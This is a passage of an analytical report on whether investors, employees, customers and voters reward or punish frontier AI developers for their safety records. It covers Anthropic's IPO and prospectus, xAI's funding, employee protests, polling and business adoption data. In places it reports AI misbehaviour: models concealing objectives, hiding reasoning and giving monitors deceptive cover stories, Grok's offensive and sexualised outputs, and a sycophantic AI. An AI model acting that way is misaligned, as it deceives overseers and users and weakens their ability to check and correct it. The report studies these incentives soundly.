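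The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists." Both groups supported laws that closed bars on Sundays, the Baptists because they disapproved of drinking and the bootleggers because they could sell more illegal liquor. Voters couldn't tell from the bootleggers' motives whether Sunday closing was a good idea. Similarly, we can't judge a rule just by whether Anthropic would profit from it or whether Amodei is sincere.

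Developers' actions when a bill reaches its final draft would be more revealing than their essays. Compulsory outside evaluation was dropped from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law, and it is now central to the FRONTIER Act. Sacks's charge will look much weaker if the companies that endorse compulsory evaluation today are still lobbying for it when Congress starts to negotiate exemptions, and stronger if they quietly accept a version that only requires them to say whether they have used an evaluator.

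## What do investors and employees reward and punish?

A frontier developer can satisfy every regulator and still fail if it runs out of money or skilled people. Investors and employees also have more reason than most outsiders to look closely at a developer, because investors have their own money at stake and employees work with the models every day.

### Do developers with better safety grades raise more money?

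On 19 November 2026, Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering in history. It raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). That price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, up from $965 billion in May (Inquisitr, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range*, 2026). Anthropic also has the highest grade in the Future of Life Institute's index, so a good safety reputation is at least compatible with raising a lot of money.

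A company with a bad safety grade can also raise a record sum. SpaceX set the previous record when it raised $75 billion in June, four months after merging with xAI, which failed the same index.

The comparison is rough because anyone who bought SpaceX shares was also investing in rockets and satellite internet. Google DeepMind and Meta's AI teams are even worse test cases, because their parent companies earn most of their revenue from advertising and investors cannot buy shares in the AI work alone.

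Anthropic's revenue doesn't seem to follow its safety grade either. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45 per cent from the previous quarter. He calls that disappointing by Anthropic's standards and thinks the company struggled relative to OpenAI, which has a lower safety grade. He partly blames several unpopular Claude models and an impressive model from OpenAI.

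There are far too few frontier developers to support a statistical claim about survival. The index covers nine companies. If three of them closed at random, the chance that all three came from the bottom six would be 20 in 84, or about 24 per cent, so that result would be weak evidence that unsafe developers fail.

### How xAI kept its funding

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, is the hardest case for anyone who thinks investors punish unsafe developers. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team there, and no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release.

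Some of xAI's failures were also very public. In July 2025 its chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler in posts on X, Musk's social network. In January 2026, X promised that Grok would stop editing photographs of real people to show them in bikinis. Two weeks later, news broke that Tesla was investing $2 billion in xAI, and in early February SpaceX merged with xAI at a combined valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to headlines on DoNews' *xAI*, a Chinese technology news page.

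Musk also runs Tesla and SpaceX, so these two deals are poor evidence of what independent investors thought. They are better evidence that a developer with a rich enough patron doesn't need other people's approval.

SpaceX's offering in June did bring in outsiders, but some of them had no choice. According to Tech Times' *SpaceX IPO Opens at $135 on Nasdaq* (2026), passive funds tracking MSCI's stock indexes had to buy the shares within ten trading days. These funds buy according to index membership, so they can't enforce a code about safety.

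Other investors and commentators had doubts, mostly about business. McIntyre (2026) suggests in *Musk Loses The AI Race* that Musk's AI ambitions were dragging down SpaceX's more successful businesses. The research firm Morningstar valued SpaceX at $780 billion, less than half what the company was asking.

xAI never went bankrupt, but it did not survive as an independent company. All eleven of Musk's co-founders had left by the end of March 2026, and in May, within months of xAI's worst scandal, Musk dissolved it as a separate company and folded it into SpaceX. DoNews' headlines don't connect the scandal to xAI's loss of independence, though. One co-founder left because he had Lyme disease, and Musk was rebuilding the company to catch up with competitors such as OpenAI.

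xAI also found help in Washington. Bode and Masnick, in *xai*, a collection of posts on the site Techdirt, report that the Justice Department sided with the company in a lawsuit over pollution from its gas turbines in Memphis. The department argued that shutting off the power would threaten national security.

Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing capacity from SpaceX, xAI's parent, according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026). That is more than SpaceX raised from its public offering. Anthropic needed chips that SpaceX had, and xAI's failing grade apparently didn't prevent the deal. If investors do reward Anthropic for its reputation, some of that reward will go to the owner of a developer that has almost no safety reputation to lose.

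### What Anthropic told investors

Companies that want to sell shares to the American public must first file a prospectus describing their business and its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, its risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 for Meta's.

According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warns in its S-1 that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It acknowledges that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure how well aligned they are. It also warns that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from an AI catastrophe.

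This candour may not show that Anthropic is careful, since a careless company with good lawyers might write much the same thing. The State of AI, a news site, points out that for years the company could talk about existential risk with little consequence, and that such talk was even useful for standing out from competitors. A prospectus is more serious, because investors can sue over misleading statements. But the threat of a lawsuit mainly discourages a company from leaving dangers out, and shareholders seem unlikely to sue because a risk section was too frightening.

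Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down the danger in its prospectus. In his reading, it mentions existential risk only briefly, wants to sound like a normal company, and understates its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. The company also tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to use its models to build better ones. Safety researchers have long considered that process, recursive self-improvement, one of the most dangerous things a developer could pursue.

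Investors were keen to buy anyway. Anthropic had planned to sell its shares for $70 to $78 each, and they opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading, 34 per cent above the final offer price.

This enthusiasm doesn't show that investors think AI is safe. A buyer who believes there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone has no reason to buy government bonds instead, because bonds would be worthless too if that happened. In a smaller catastrophe, shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. If a company worth $1.5 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, its shareholders would lose at most $1.5 trillion and other people would bear the rest. So a share price can reflect only a fraction of the harm a developer might do.

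Investors also look for things other than safety. Before the offering, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, scored Anthropic on five weighted dimensions, none of which covered how safe its models are. The closest was governance, where the open questions included whether the founders would control the votes and whether the Long-Term Benefit Trust would keep its status.

The prospectus sets out who controls Anthropic. According to *Anthropic's dual-class share structure*, a Fortune report from October 2026, the trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold the company's stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company, a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything else. Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he considers a good governance body but not an AI safety body. An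 online critique, *What could be more topical on the EAF*, calls the trust and the board weak, opaque and open to investors' influence.

Outside shareholders therefore can't vote the founders out, whether they want Anthropic to be more reckless or more careful.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated purpose. Willison (2026) quotes that purpose from company documents: "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where only shareholders can sue directors for getting the balance wrong, even though the intended beneficiary is humanity. This status probably protects directors who choose caution more than it forces directors to be cautious.

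### Did dropping the pause pledge cost Anthropic anything?

Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause in February 2026. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a blog post, sets the history of the pledge beside the company's valuation. With the November offering added, it looks like this:

| Date | Pause pledge | Anthropic's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic adopted the pledge (2023) | In place | $4 billion |
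| September 2025 | In place | $183 billion |
| February 2026 | Dropped | $380 billion |
| May 2026 | Gone | $965 billion |
| November 2026 | Gone | About $1.5 trillion |

Investors valued Anthropic two and a half times as highly in May as in February. Earlier disapproval from specialists had made no visible difference either. According to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, another blog post, SaferAI cut its rating of Anthropic in October 2024, after an earlier weakening of the policy, and cut it again a year later.

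The formal theory predicts that openly abandoning a code reduces approval, and there is no sign of that here. But Anthropic's revenue was growing so fast in those months that a penalty of even 10 or 20 per cent could have gone unnoticed. Tech Trenches, which is plainly suspicious of the company, does not claim that its valuation caused the change of policy.

More basically, the theory predicts a penalty only from an audience that expected the company to follow the code. Few investors probably expected Anthropic to stop training, let alone wanted it to. Some may have seen the pledge as a risk to their investment and been relieved when Anthropic dropped it. The people who felt betrayed were mostly safety researchers and campaigners, who don't fund the company.

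### Two trading days in November

Economists usually measure how investors react to news with an event study. They estimate how a share normally moves with the market, then subtract the normal movement from what happened on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here α is the share's usual drift and β is how strongly it follows the market. There don't seem to be any good event studies of AI safety incidents yet. Two days soon after Anthropic's offering show why such studies would be difficult.

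Before the market opened on 24 November, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their strongest models were safe to release. Anthropic's shares then fell 9 per cent, dropping below the offer price for the first time. However, *Anthropic Tumbles 9%, Trades Below IPO Price Despite Canaccord's $135 Target* (Moadel, 2026) reports that CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power for AI, fell 8 per cent the same day. If we treat those two as the market, with α = 0 and β = 1, Anthropic's abnormal return was only −1 per cent.

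But that calculation may hide the effect it is meant to measure. *OpenAI and Anthropic staff fear top AI models are too dangerous* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) points out that models companies hold back earn no revenue, and that the prices of chip and data-centre companies assume new models will keep arriving on schedule. The same safety news could therefore have pushed down all three shares. There were also other possible causes. Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blames the two classes of shares, rising interest rates on government debt, and a gap in profits. Nobody could estimate the normal behaviour of Anthropic's shares either, because they had traded for only a few days.

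But six days later, the shares jumped by about 7 per cent when the market opened, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). The rise came after Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

Investors may have been rewarding caution, but some buyers may instead have been excited about how powerful Anthropic's models were, since rumours had spread over the weekend that it had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The delay also wasn't entirely news, because an Anthropic spokesperson had already mentioned delays to training in the Axios report of 24 November, the day the shares fell. Investors can hardly have both punished and rewarded the same delay, so other things must have been moving the price.

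Anthropic's shares closed at $91.88 on 4 December, above the offer price, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s ANT Falls More Than 2% in Dec. 7 Overnight Trading* (2026). Whatever investors thought of the employees' fears, those fears hadn't done lasting damage to the share price.

### Can only profit-seekers stay at the frontier?

Some critics think it makes little difference what a developer's leaders believe about safety. Their argument goes roughly like this:

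1. Staying at the frontier takes so much computing power that only large technology companies and very large investors can pay for it.
2. These backers need a return on their money.
3. A developer that might refuse to release a finished model, for reasons beyond the risk of being sued, is a worse investment than one that would release it.
4. Backers will therefore move their money and chips to developers that put profit first, and the others will fall behind or change.

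If this is right, developers keep a safety commitment only until it becomes expensive. Anthropic's dropped pledge fits this prediction well. The argument's third step is the weakest, because a backer might reasonably prefer a developer that avoids disasters, and many safety improvements also make the product more reliable.

OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the best-known test. The company was controlled by a non-profit board, which owed its duty to OpenAI's mission rather than to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. It gave the public no examples.

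Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but had no seat on the board. By Monday, it had offered jobs to Altman and to any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned. Altman returned within five days, and only one of the four directors who had removed him kept a seat.

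The directors had the legal power to choose the chief executive, but they couldn't make anyone keep working for them. That supports the argument's main claim about who holds power, but it is weaker evidence about safety because the directors weren't trying to pause anything. The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI and attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to worries about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, has said that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

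Employees also had money at stake. OpenAI had been arranging for them to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale in doubt. A board that had explained itself clearly in public, or whose staff had less money at stake, might have kept more support.

Anthropic held back a model in 2026 and no backer withdrew, which seems to count against the argument. But the company was in a good position to delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion at the time of the prospectus, and the founders control most votes. On the other hand, Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, six times its cash, so it will need customers and investors for years.

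A six-week delay is also cheap. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was about $1.3 billion a week. If the new model would have raised sales by a fifth, six weeks without it would cost about $1.6 billion, or 0.1 per cent of a $1.5 trillion valuation. Losing the lead for good would cost far more. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. No leading developer has yet paused long enough to show whether its backers would stay.

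### What employees can do

Employees can catch a breach that the public never hears about, and researchers who know how to train a frontier model are very hard to replace. This gives them power over their employer, which they can use by complaining or leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman called these voice and exit.

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter in which they asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They addressed the government rather than their employers, whereas the 700 who signed OpenAI's letter in 2023 threatened to leave immediately and got most of what they wanted within days.

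Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 because of its reputation for safety and resigned that September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* reports his warning that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". According to The State of AI, he described Anthropic's safety work as sincere but hard to protect while competitors are moving. A visible safety practice had helped Anthropic recruit him, and he left after seeing the company from the inside. That is close to what the theory predicts, although his complaint was about the whole race as well as his employer.

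Resignations like this attract attention, but they can also weaken the pressure for safety inside a company. Suppose that 300 of a developer's 1,000 researchers are seriously worried about safety. If 100 of them resign and only one in ten of their replacements is worried, the proportion of worried researchers falls from 30 per cent to 21 per cent.

Speaking out has its own risks. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, an Associated Press report from that month, gives both accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests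 before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job.

Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three researchers shared. Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator. But even if the dismissals were fully justified, other employees may now hesitate to talk to evaluators, and outside evaluation works much less well if staff are afraid to tell evaluators where to look. The three researchers wrote that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

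*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report of 24 November, drew on more than two dozen sources. Mills writes that the strongest internal models had sometimes hidden their reasoning or given their human monitors a deceptive cover story. Some insiders thought researchers could fix these problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. Employees also told her they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. The sources aren't a representative sample, and alarmed people are probably more likely to talk to a reporter, but these sources have direct knowledge of models that almost nobody else has seen.

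By Anthropic's first day of trading, its audiences had come to judge it very differently. Investors bid up the shares while more than 100 protesters gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters, where Coxon spoke to them. Days earlier, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety had declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a company losing allies who had helped to create it. Employees fall between the investors and the critics, because many own shares and also worry about what they are building.

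### Did employees change what the companies did?

Days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for developers to improve their models more slowly. By the end of November, Anthropic had delayed its next model and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It was also moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

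These are changes in conduct, and reassigning people who could have been building the next model is a significant sacrifice, but it is harder to show that employees caused the changes. Amodei gave other reasons for his change of mind, starting with how quickly AI had advanced since the summer. He described the delay as proactive and said that no incident had prompted it. A company that depends on worried researchers still has a good reason to show them that it shares their worries. But Amodei may have reached the same conclusions as his staff from the same evidence.

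The changes are also smaller than what many critics want. Anthropic says it will try the waiting period that Amodei proposed in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, but for 14 days instead of 60 to 90. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction, but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement.

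Anthropic says it may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. Its employees will be able to judge whether the work on security and alignment is good enough to resume training, but most of its shareholders will have to rely on what the company tells them.

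## What do customers and the public reward and punish?

Most of the people a frontier developer depends on have never worked for such a company or chosen to buy its shares. They use its products, answer pollsters' questions and vote. These behaviors should be considered separately, because someone can distrust OpenAI, use ChatGPT every day and never think about AI when voting.

### What people tell pollsters

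Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked American adults in September how much they trusted the leaders of AI companies. Forty-five per cent said not at all, 29 per cent said not so much, and only 3 per cent said a lot.

Other pollsters asked different questions and got similar answers. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025 but still above the figures for 2023 and 2024. Among adults under 30 the fall was steeper, from 30 to 20 per cent. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) uses a May survey of 1,048 adults by the polling company Morning Consult. The survey showed respondents a list of statements about American AI companies, and only 13 per cent agreed that the companies sincerely want to limit the harm their products might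 do.

A question's wording can greatly change the result. Quinnipiac found that 73 per cent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In Morning Consult's survey, only 20 per cent agreed that there was a real risk of AI companies' products ending civilisation. Both results could be right, because people can be somewhat concerned about something they consider unlikely, and they tend to tick fewer items on a long list than they would agree to if asked about each one separately.

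Distrust hasn't stopped people from using AI. Laughlin reports that in April 2026, 49 per cent of Americans said they used chatbots, up from 31 per cent two years earlier. Average net trust in ten leading AI brands (the share who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) fell from about 12 points in October 2025 to 8.5 in April 2026, while use kept rising.

### Can people tell the developers apart?

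A developer can't win customers by being safer than its competitors unless people can tell the companies apart. In *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?*, Alvarez, Clark and Halsey (2026) asked 2,187 registered voters in March which companies on a list they had heard of. Seventy-four per cent had heard of OpenAI, 47 per cent of Anthropic and 15 per cent of xAI. Only 1.8 per cent claimed to have heard of Moros, a company the researchers had invented, which suggests that few respondents claimed to know companies they didn't.

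Some people know an AI product but not its maker. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 51 per cent of adults had heard of xAI's Grok, and 51 per cent had heard of Claude.

People can also have heard of a company without having a view of its safety. Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026) collected spoken answers to open questions from 1,087 adults. When asked whether they had strong feelings about any of six AI companies, most had little to say because they didn't know enough to tell the companies apart. Laughlin similarly found that 73 per cent of adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic.

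This makes one poll result harder to interpret. According to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026), more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 told a CNBC survey that they didn't trust Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI. About 70 per cent distrusted Sam Altman and Mark Zuckerberg. Amodei had the worst result of the three, although his company has the best safety grade. But he is much less famous than Zuckerberg, and many young people may have said they didn't trust him because they didn't know who he was.

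People who do know the companies rate them quite differently. In Axios and The Harris Poll's annual reputation ranking, respondents rate only companies they say they are familiar with. Anthropic came 15th out of 100 this year and OpenAI 68th (Axios, 2026). The ranking covers six aspects of reputation, so it doesn't measure perceived safety.

For *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market*, Zou (2026) surveyed 1,999 American users of AI assistants in June. Among respondents who ranked both Claude and the rival assistant for trustworthiness, 59 per cent put Claude above ChatGPT and 66 per cent put it above Google's Gemini. Of Claude users, 76 per cent placed it among their three most trusted assistants, compared with 41 per cent of those who had heard of it but didn't use it. Zou describes this trust as earned through use, but acknowledges that people who already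 trusted Claude may have been more likely to try it.

Familiarity with a brand can earn a developer as much public trust as its safety record. In Laughlin's figures, 17 per cent of adults trust Anthropic and 9 per cent distrust it, so about 65 per cent of those with an opinion trust it. The equivalent share for Gemini is about 72 per cent, although Google DeepMind has a lower safety grade than Anthropic. Zou found that 60 per cent of people who had heard of Gemini but never used it ranked it in their top three, plausibly because they knew Google.

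The public and the experts agree about the bottom of the table. Among people who have heard of xAI, 37 per cent distrust it, making it the fifth most distrusted of the 3,198 brands that Morning Consult tracks in the United States. When Slingshot Strategies asked about the scandal in which Grok produced sexualised images of women and children, the most common response was outrage. But 13 per cent had never heard of the scandal, and people's opinions of Grok generally depended more on their opinion of Elon Musk than on the product.

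### The weekend people deleted ChatGPT

On 27 February 2026, Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract over its limits on military use of Claude, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the next day. People who disapproved could switch apps within minutes, because ChatGPT and Claude do similar things and both have free versions.

*ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) cites estimates from the app-tracking company Sensor Tower that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often that Saturday as on the day before, and that one-star reviews rose by 775 per cent. Claude, which had been 124th in Apple's American app chart a month earlier, was now first.

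However, the number of people using ChatGPT barely changed. According to Lee, its daily American users were only 2 per cent below the previous week, and its worldwide users rose on the Monday. Uninstalls can quadruple without removing many users if few people uninstall the app on a normal day. Visits to ChatGPT's website fell further, by 17 per cent, but Lee seems to compare a Sunday with a Monday, when more people are at work.

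Switching could also affect Claude's audience far more than ChatGPT's, because ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times as large. If 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users had switched to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60 per cent.

FOX 13 News' *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* reports that QuitGPT, the boycott's organiser, claimed more than 2.5 million participants. That is less than 0.3 per cent of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, and the count includes people who only shared news of the boycott on social media. The Algorithmic Bridge's *How Many People Does It Take to Kill a ChatGPT?* reports that ChatGPT's share of the American mobile market had already fallen from 69 to 45 per cent in the year before the dispute. In June, Zou found that 58 per cent of AI users still relied mainly on ChatGPT and 7 per cent on Claude.

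*Pathways to AGI* (2026) takes the surge as a sign that Anthropic's mission and commercial interests may be more compatible than critics had assumed. They were compatible that weekend, at least among consumers. But the new users were rewarding a refusal to help with mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, a position anyone can understand from a headline. Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development in the same month, and there is no sign that app users noticed.

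Even approval of the refusal depended on the question's wording. Slingshot Strategies found that people mostly opposed using AI in war when asked in general terms, but a plurality supported it when told that the American military had used AI to identify more than 2,000 targets in Iran.

### What businesses buy

Ramp, which provides corporate cards and handles invoices, publishes the share of its American business customers that pay each AI company. Its figures cover the months on either side of the dispute:

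| Month | Pay Anthropic | Pay OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Anthropic's largest monthly gain came in March, just after the dispute and while the Pentagon was labelling the company a supply chain risk. Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* concludes that businesses disregarded the government's warning. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that the label cost it billions, because Ramp counts customers rather than revenue, and a single military contractor can spend more than thousands of small firms.

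It is harder to argue that the dispute caused the gain. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) already described a surge in January. Anthropic gained 2.8 percentage points that month and 4.9 in February, nearly all of it before the Pentagon cancelled the contract. The 6.2 points it gained in March could therefore be the same trend continuing.

Business customers seem to have been more concerned with cost and reliability than with safety. When Anthropic overtook OpenAI in April, Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* listed the main threats to its lead as high costs, frequent outages and changes that made Claude more expensive to run. By August OpenAI was recovering, according to Ramp data reported in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (Kitson, 2026).

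xAI is the best evidence that a poor safety record needn't put businesses off. Kharazian (2026), in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*, reports that 6.3 per cent of Ramp's customers paid the company in October. That was up from 4.1 per cent in September, and made it the fastest-growing software company in Ramp's data. Kharazian, who is Ramp's lead economist, credits its coding tool, a popular agent and plenty of computing power. Consumers weren't all put off either: in Zou's June survey, about a fifth of AI users had used Grok in the past month, though fewer than 2 per cent relied mainly on it.

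Ramp's customers aren't typical of American business. Kharazian finds that 1 per cent of businesses provide 80 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from this group, and that most of those businesses are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services. Engineering teams account for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department. An engineer choosing a coding tool will probably care more about whether the code works than about the AI company's policy on biological weapons.

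Hospitals and banks are more likely to ask for documents before they buy. Common requests are a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a supplier's controls over matters such as data security, and a certificate for ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. ISO 42001, a newer standard for managing AI, covers whether a company has procedures for dealing with AI risks, so a certificate doesn't show that a particular model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

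Suppliers choose and pay the firms that issue these documents, as the factories in Gujarat originally did. There seems to be no good public evidence on how carefully buyers read them. A purchasing manager may only need to show that the file is complete, and even one who reads every page will mostly learn how the supplier protects customers' data. Gioino writes in Fortune that Amodei says Anthropic's emphasis on safety has reassured corporate buyers that its models are less risky. That may be true, but a buyer worried about leaked records and unreliable answers isn't checking for the dangers that safety frameworks describe.

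### Experiments with labels

Sales figures can't show whether a safety claim persuaded anyone, because companies that make different claims also sell different products. An experiment can hold the product constant and change only the claim. No experiment seems to have done this with a frontier developer's safety framework or an outside evaluator's verdict, so the nearest evidence comes from studies of labels and privacy.

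In *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) had 478 people read guidelines for either "trustworthy" or "reliable" AI before judging three situations involving AI in cars. The word "trustworthy" did not significantly change these judgments, but it led people to see the technology as easier to use and more benevolent.

Warnings have been just as weak. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), a preregistered experiment with 2,610 people, tested labels on an AI system that flattered its users. Participants saw either no label or one of three increasingly severe ones. The mildest, which only said that the system was AI, had no detectable effect. The other two lowered trust in the system's morals by 0.16 to 0.18 standard deviations. At 0.18, about 43 per cent of people who saw the warning still trusted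 its morals more than the average person who didn't see it. The labels did little to stop the AI from influencing people.

Studies of whether certificates raise trust have had mixed results. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites research in which seals on shopping websites raised trust and other research in which labels had no effect. *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) describes one proposed explanation: labels work best for systems people find moderately trustworthy, because people who already trust a product don't need a label and those who deeply distrust it won't believe one.

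Privacy studies come closer to measuring what people would pay. Zou gave each person six choices between two imaginary subscription plans that varied in price and in how they treated users' data. She estimated the dollar value of each feature by comparing its effect on people's choices with the effect of each extra dollar. People would pay $11.20 a month to stop humans from reading their conversations, but only $2.97 to stop the company from training models on them.

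These dollar amounts were hypothetical. More than 80 per cent of the same people said they were concerned about how companies used their conversations, but only 18 per cent had ever paid for a plan with better privacy. About 60 per cent didn't know whether their assistant trained on what they typed. Those who did know had taken more steps to protect themselves, even after accounting for how concerned they were.

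People may pay more when they can be sure of what they are getting. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), an experiment with 610 people and real money, participants could bid for a perfectly accurate label showing whether an AI system would handle their data safely. On average, they offered slightly more than the label was worth to them in theory. No frontier developer can offer a perfectly accurate label on catastrophic risk. Even if one could, customers would probably pay less for it than for a privacy label, which protects them personally.

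### Should a company warn people about its own product?

Anthropic has told the public that AI could be catastrophic and that Anthropic is the company most serious about preventing this. In *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, Gioino (2026) argues that this message backfires because constant talk of safety reminds people of danger and makes the whole industry sound unsafe.

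She draws a comparison with airlines. According to the historian Richard Popp, by the 1930s they were following unwritten rules that kept any hint of danger out of their advertisements. They didn't show mountains, night flights, large bodies of water or maintenance work. Pan Am broke these rules in the 1980s, when it responded to hijackings and bomb threats with a campaign about its safety. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people.

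Earlier in August, Amodei had given a different explanation for the public's distrust. In a post on X, he argued that people were negative because the industry had not yet delivered enough of the benefits it had promised, such as cures for diseases, and not because of what he and other chief executives had said about risks.

Polls can't show which explanation is right, but they offer some evidence against both. Laughlin found that seven of the ten leading AI brands lost net trust in the year to April 2026, but Anthropic gained 1.4 points despite its warnings. Gemini gained 6 points, and it seems unlikely that Google had made enough progress in curing disease by then to explain the gain. ChatGPT's net trust is 72 in India and 18 in the United States. That could be because Americans hear more of the warnings, or because people in the two countries expect AI to affect their jobs very differently.

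A third of Americans in Laughlin's survey think AI companies dismiss or play down legitimate concerns about risk, and only 13 per cent think the companies are upfront about it. A company that stops mentioning danger is unlikely to reassure anyone who suspects a cover-up. But candour can also draw criticism, as when several people told Slingshot Strategies that it made no sense for Musk to warn about AI while building it.

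The airline comparison is also flawed because Pan Am told passengers that they were safe, whereas Amodei tells people that the technology is dangerous. A bombing would make a promise of safety look false but a warning look accurate. And airlines could leave danger out of their advertisements because regulators and crash investigators were dealing with it. If frontier developers stopped talking about catastrophic risk, no comparable system would make up for their silence.

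Gioino may well be right that warnings are bad marketing. But lower trust could also make the public safer, if people who no longer assume a developer has everything under control ask for someone to check.

### Asking politicians to act

Polls show strong public support for safety checks on AI companies. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 per cent supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Verasight's June survey of 1,690 adults, reported in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), found that 89 per cent wanted companies to disclose their safety tests and the same percentage wanted independent review before release. Eighty per cent would let the federal government block a risky system.

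Quinnipiac's wording is more informative than Verasight's because people readily agree with safety when a question doesn't mention the trade-offs. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) went further by having voters choose between policies. They preferred mandatory standards to every alternative. The institute campaigns on AI policy and chose which alternatives to offer, but independent pollsters' results point the same way.

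Developers get little credit for asking to be regulated. When Verasight asked adults about the rules AI companies had proposed for their own industry, 43 per cent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Most of the rest weren't sure.

This support has changed surprisingly little. Few policies are more popular than independent review before release, yet legislators in both California and New York removed mandatory outside evaluation from their bills. Industry lobbyists care about little besides this issue, but a politician can ignore what 89 per cent of people want if hardly any of them will change their vote over it. These polls don't measure how many would.

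Public pressure also falls on the whole industry, because most people can't tell the companies apart. A careful AI developer could suffer for a competitor's accident, as chemical companies did after Bhopal, so it has good reason to want strict rules for everyone. Sharing the blame also gives a careless developer less reason to improve.

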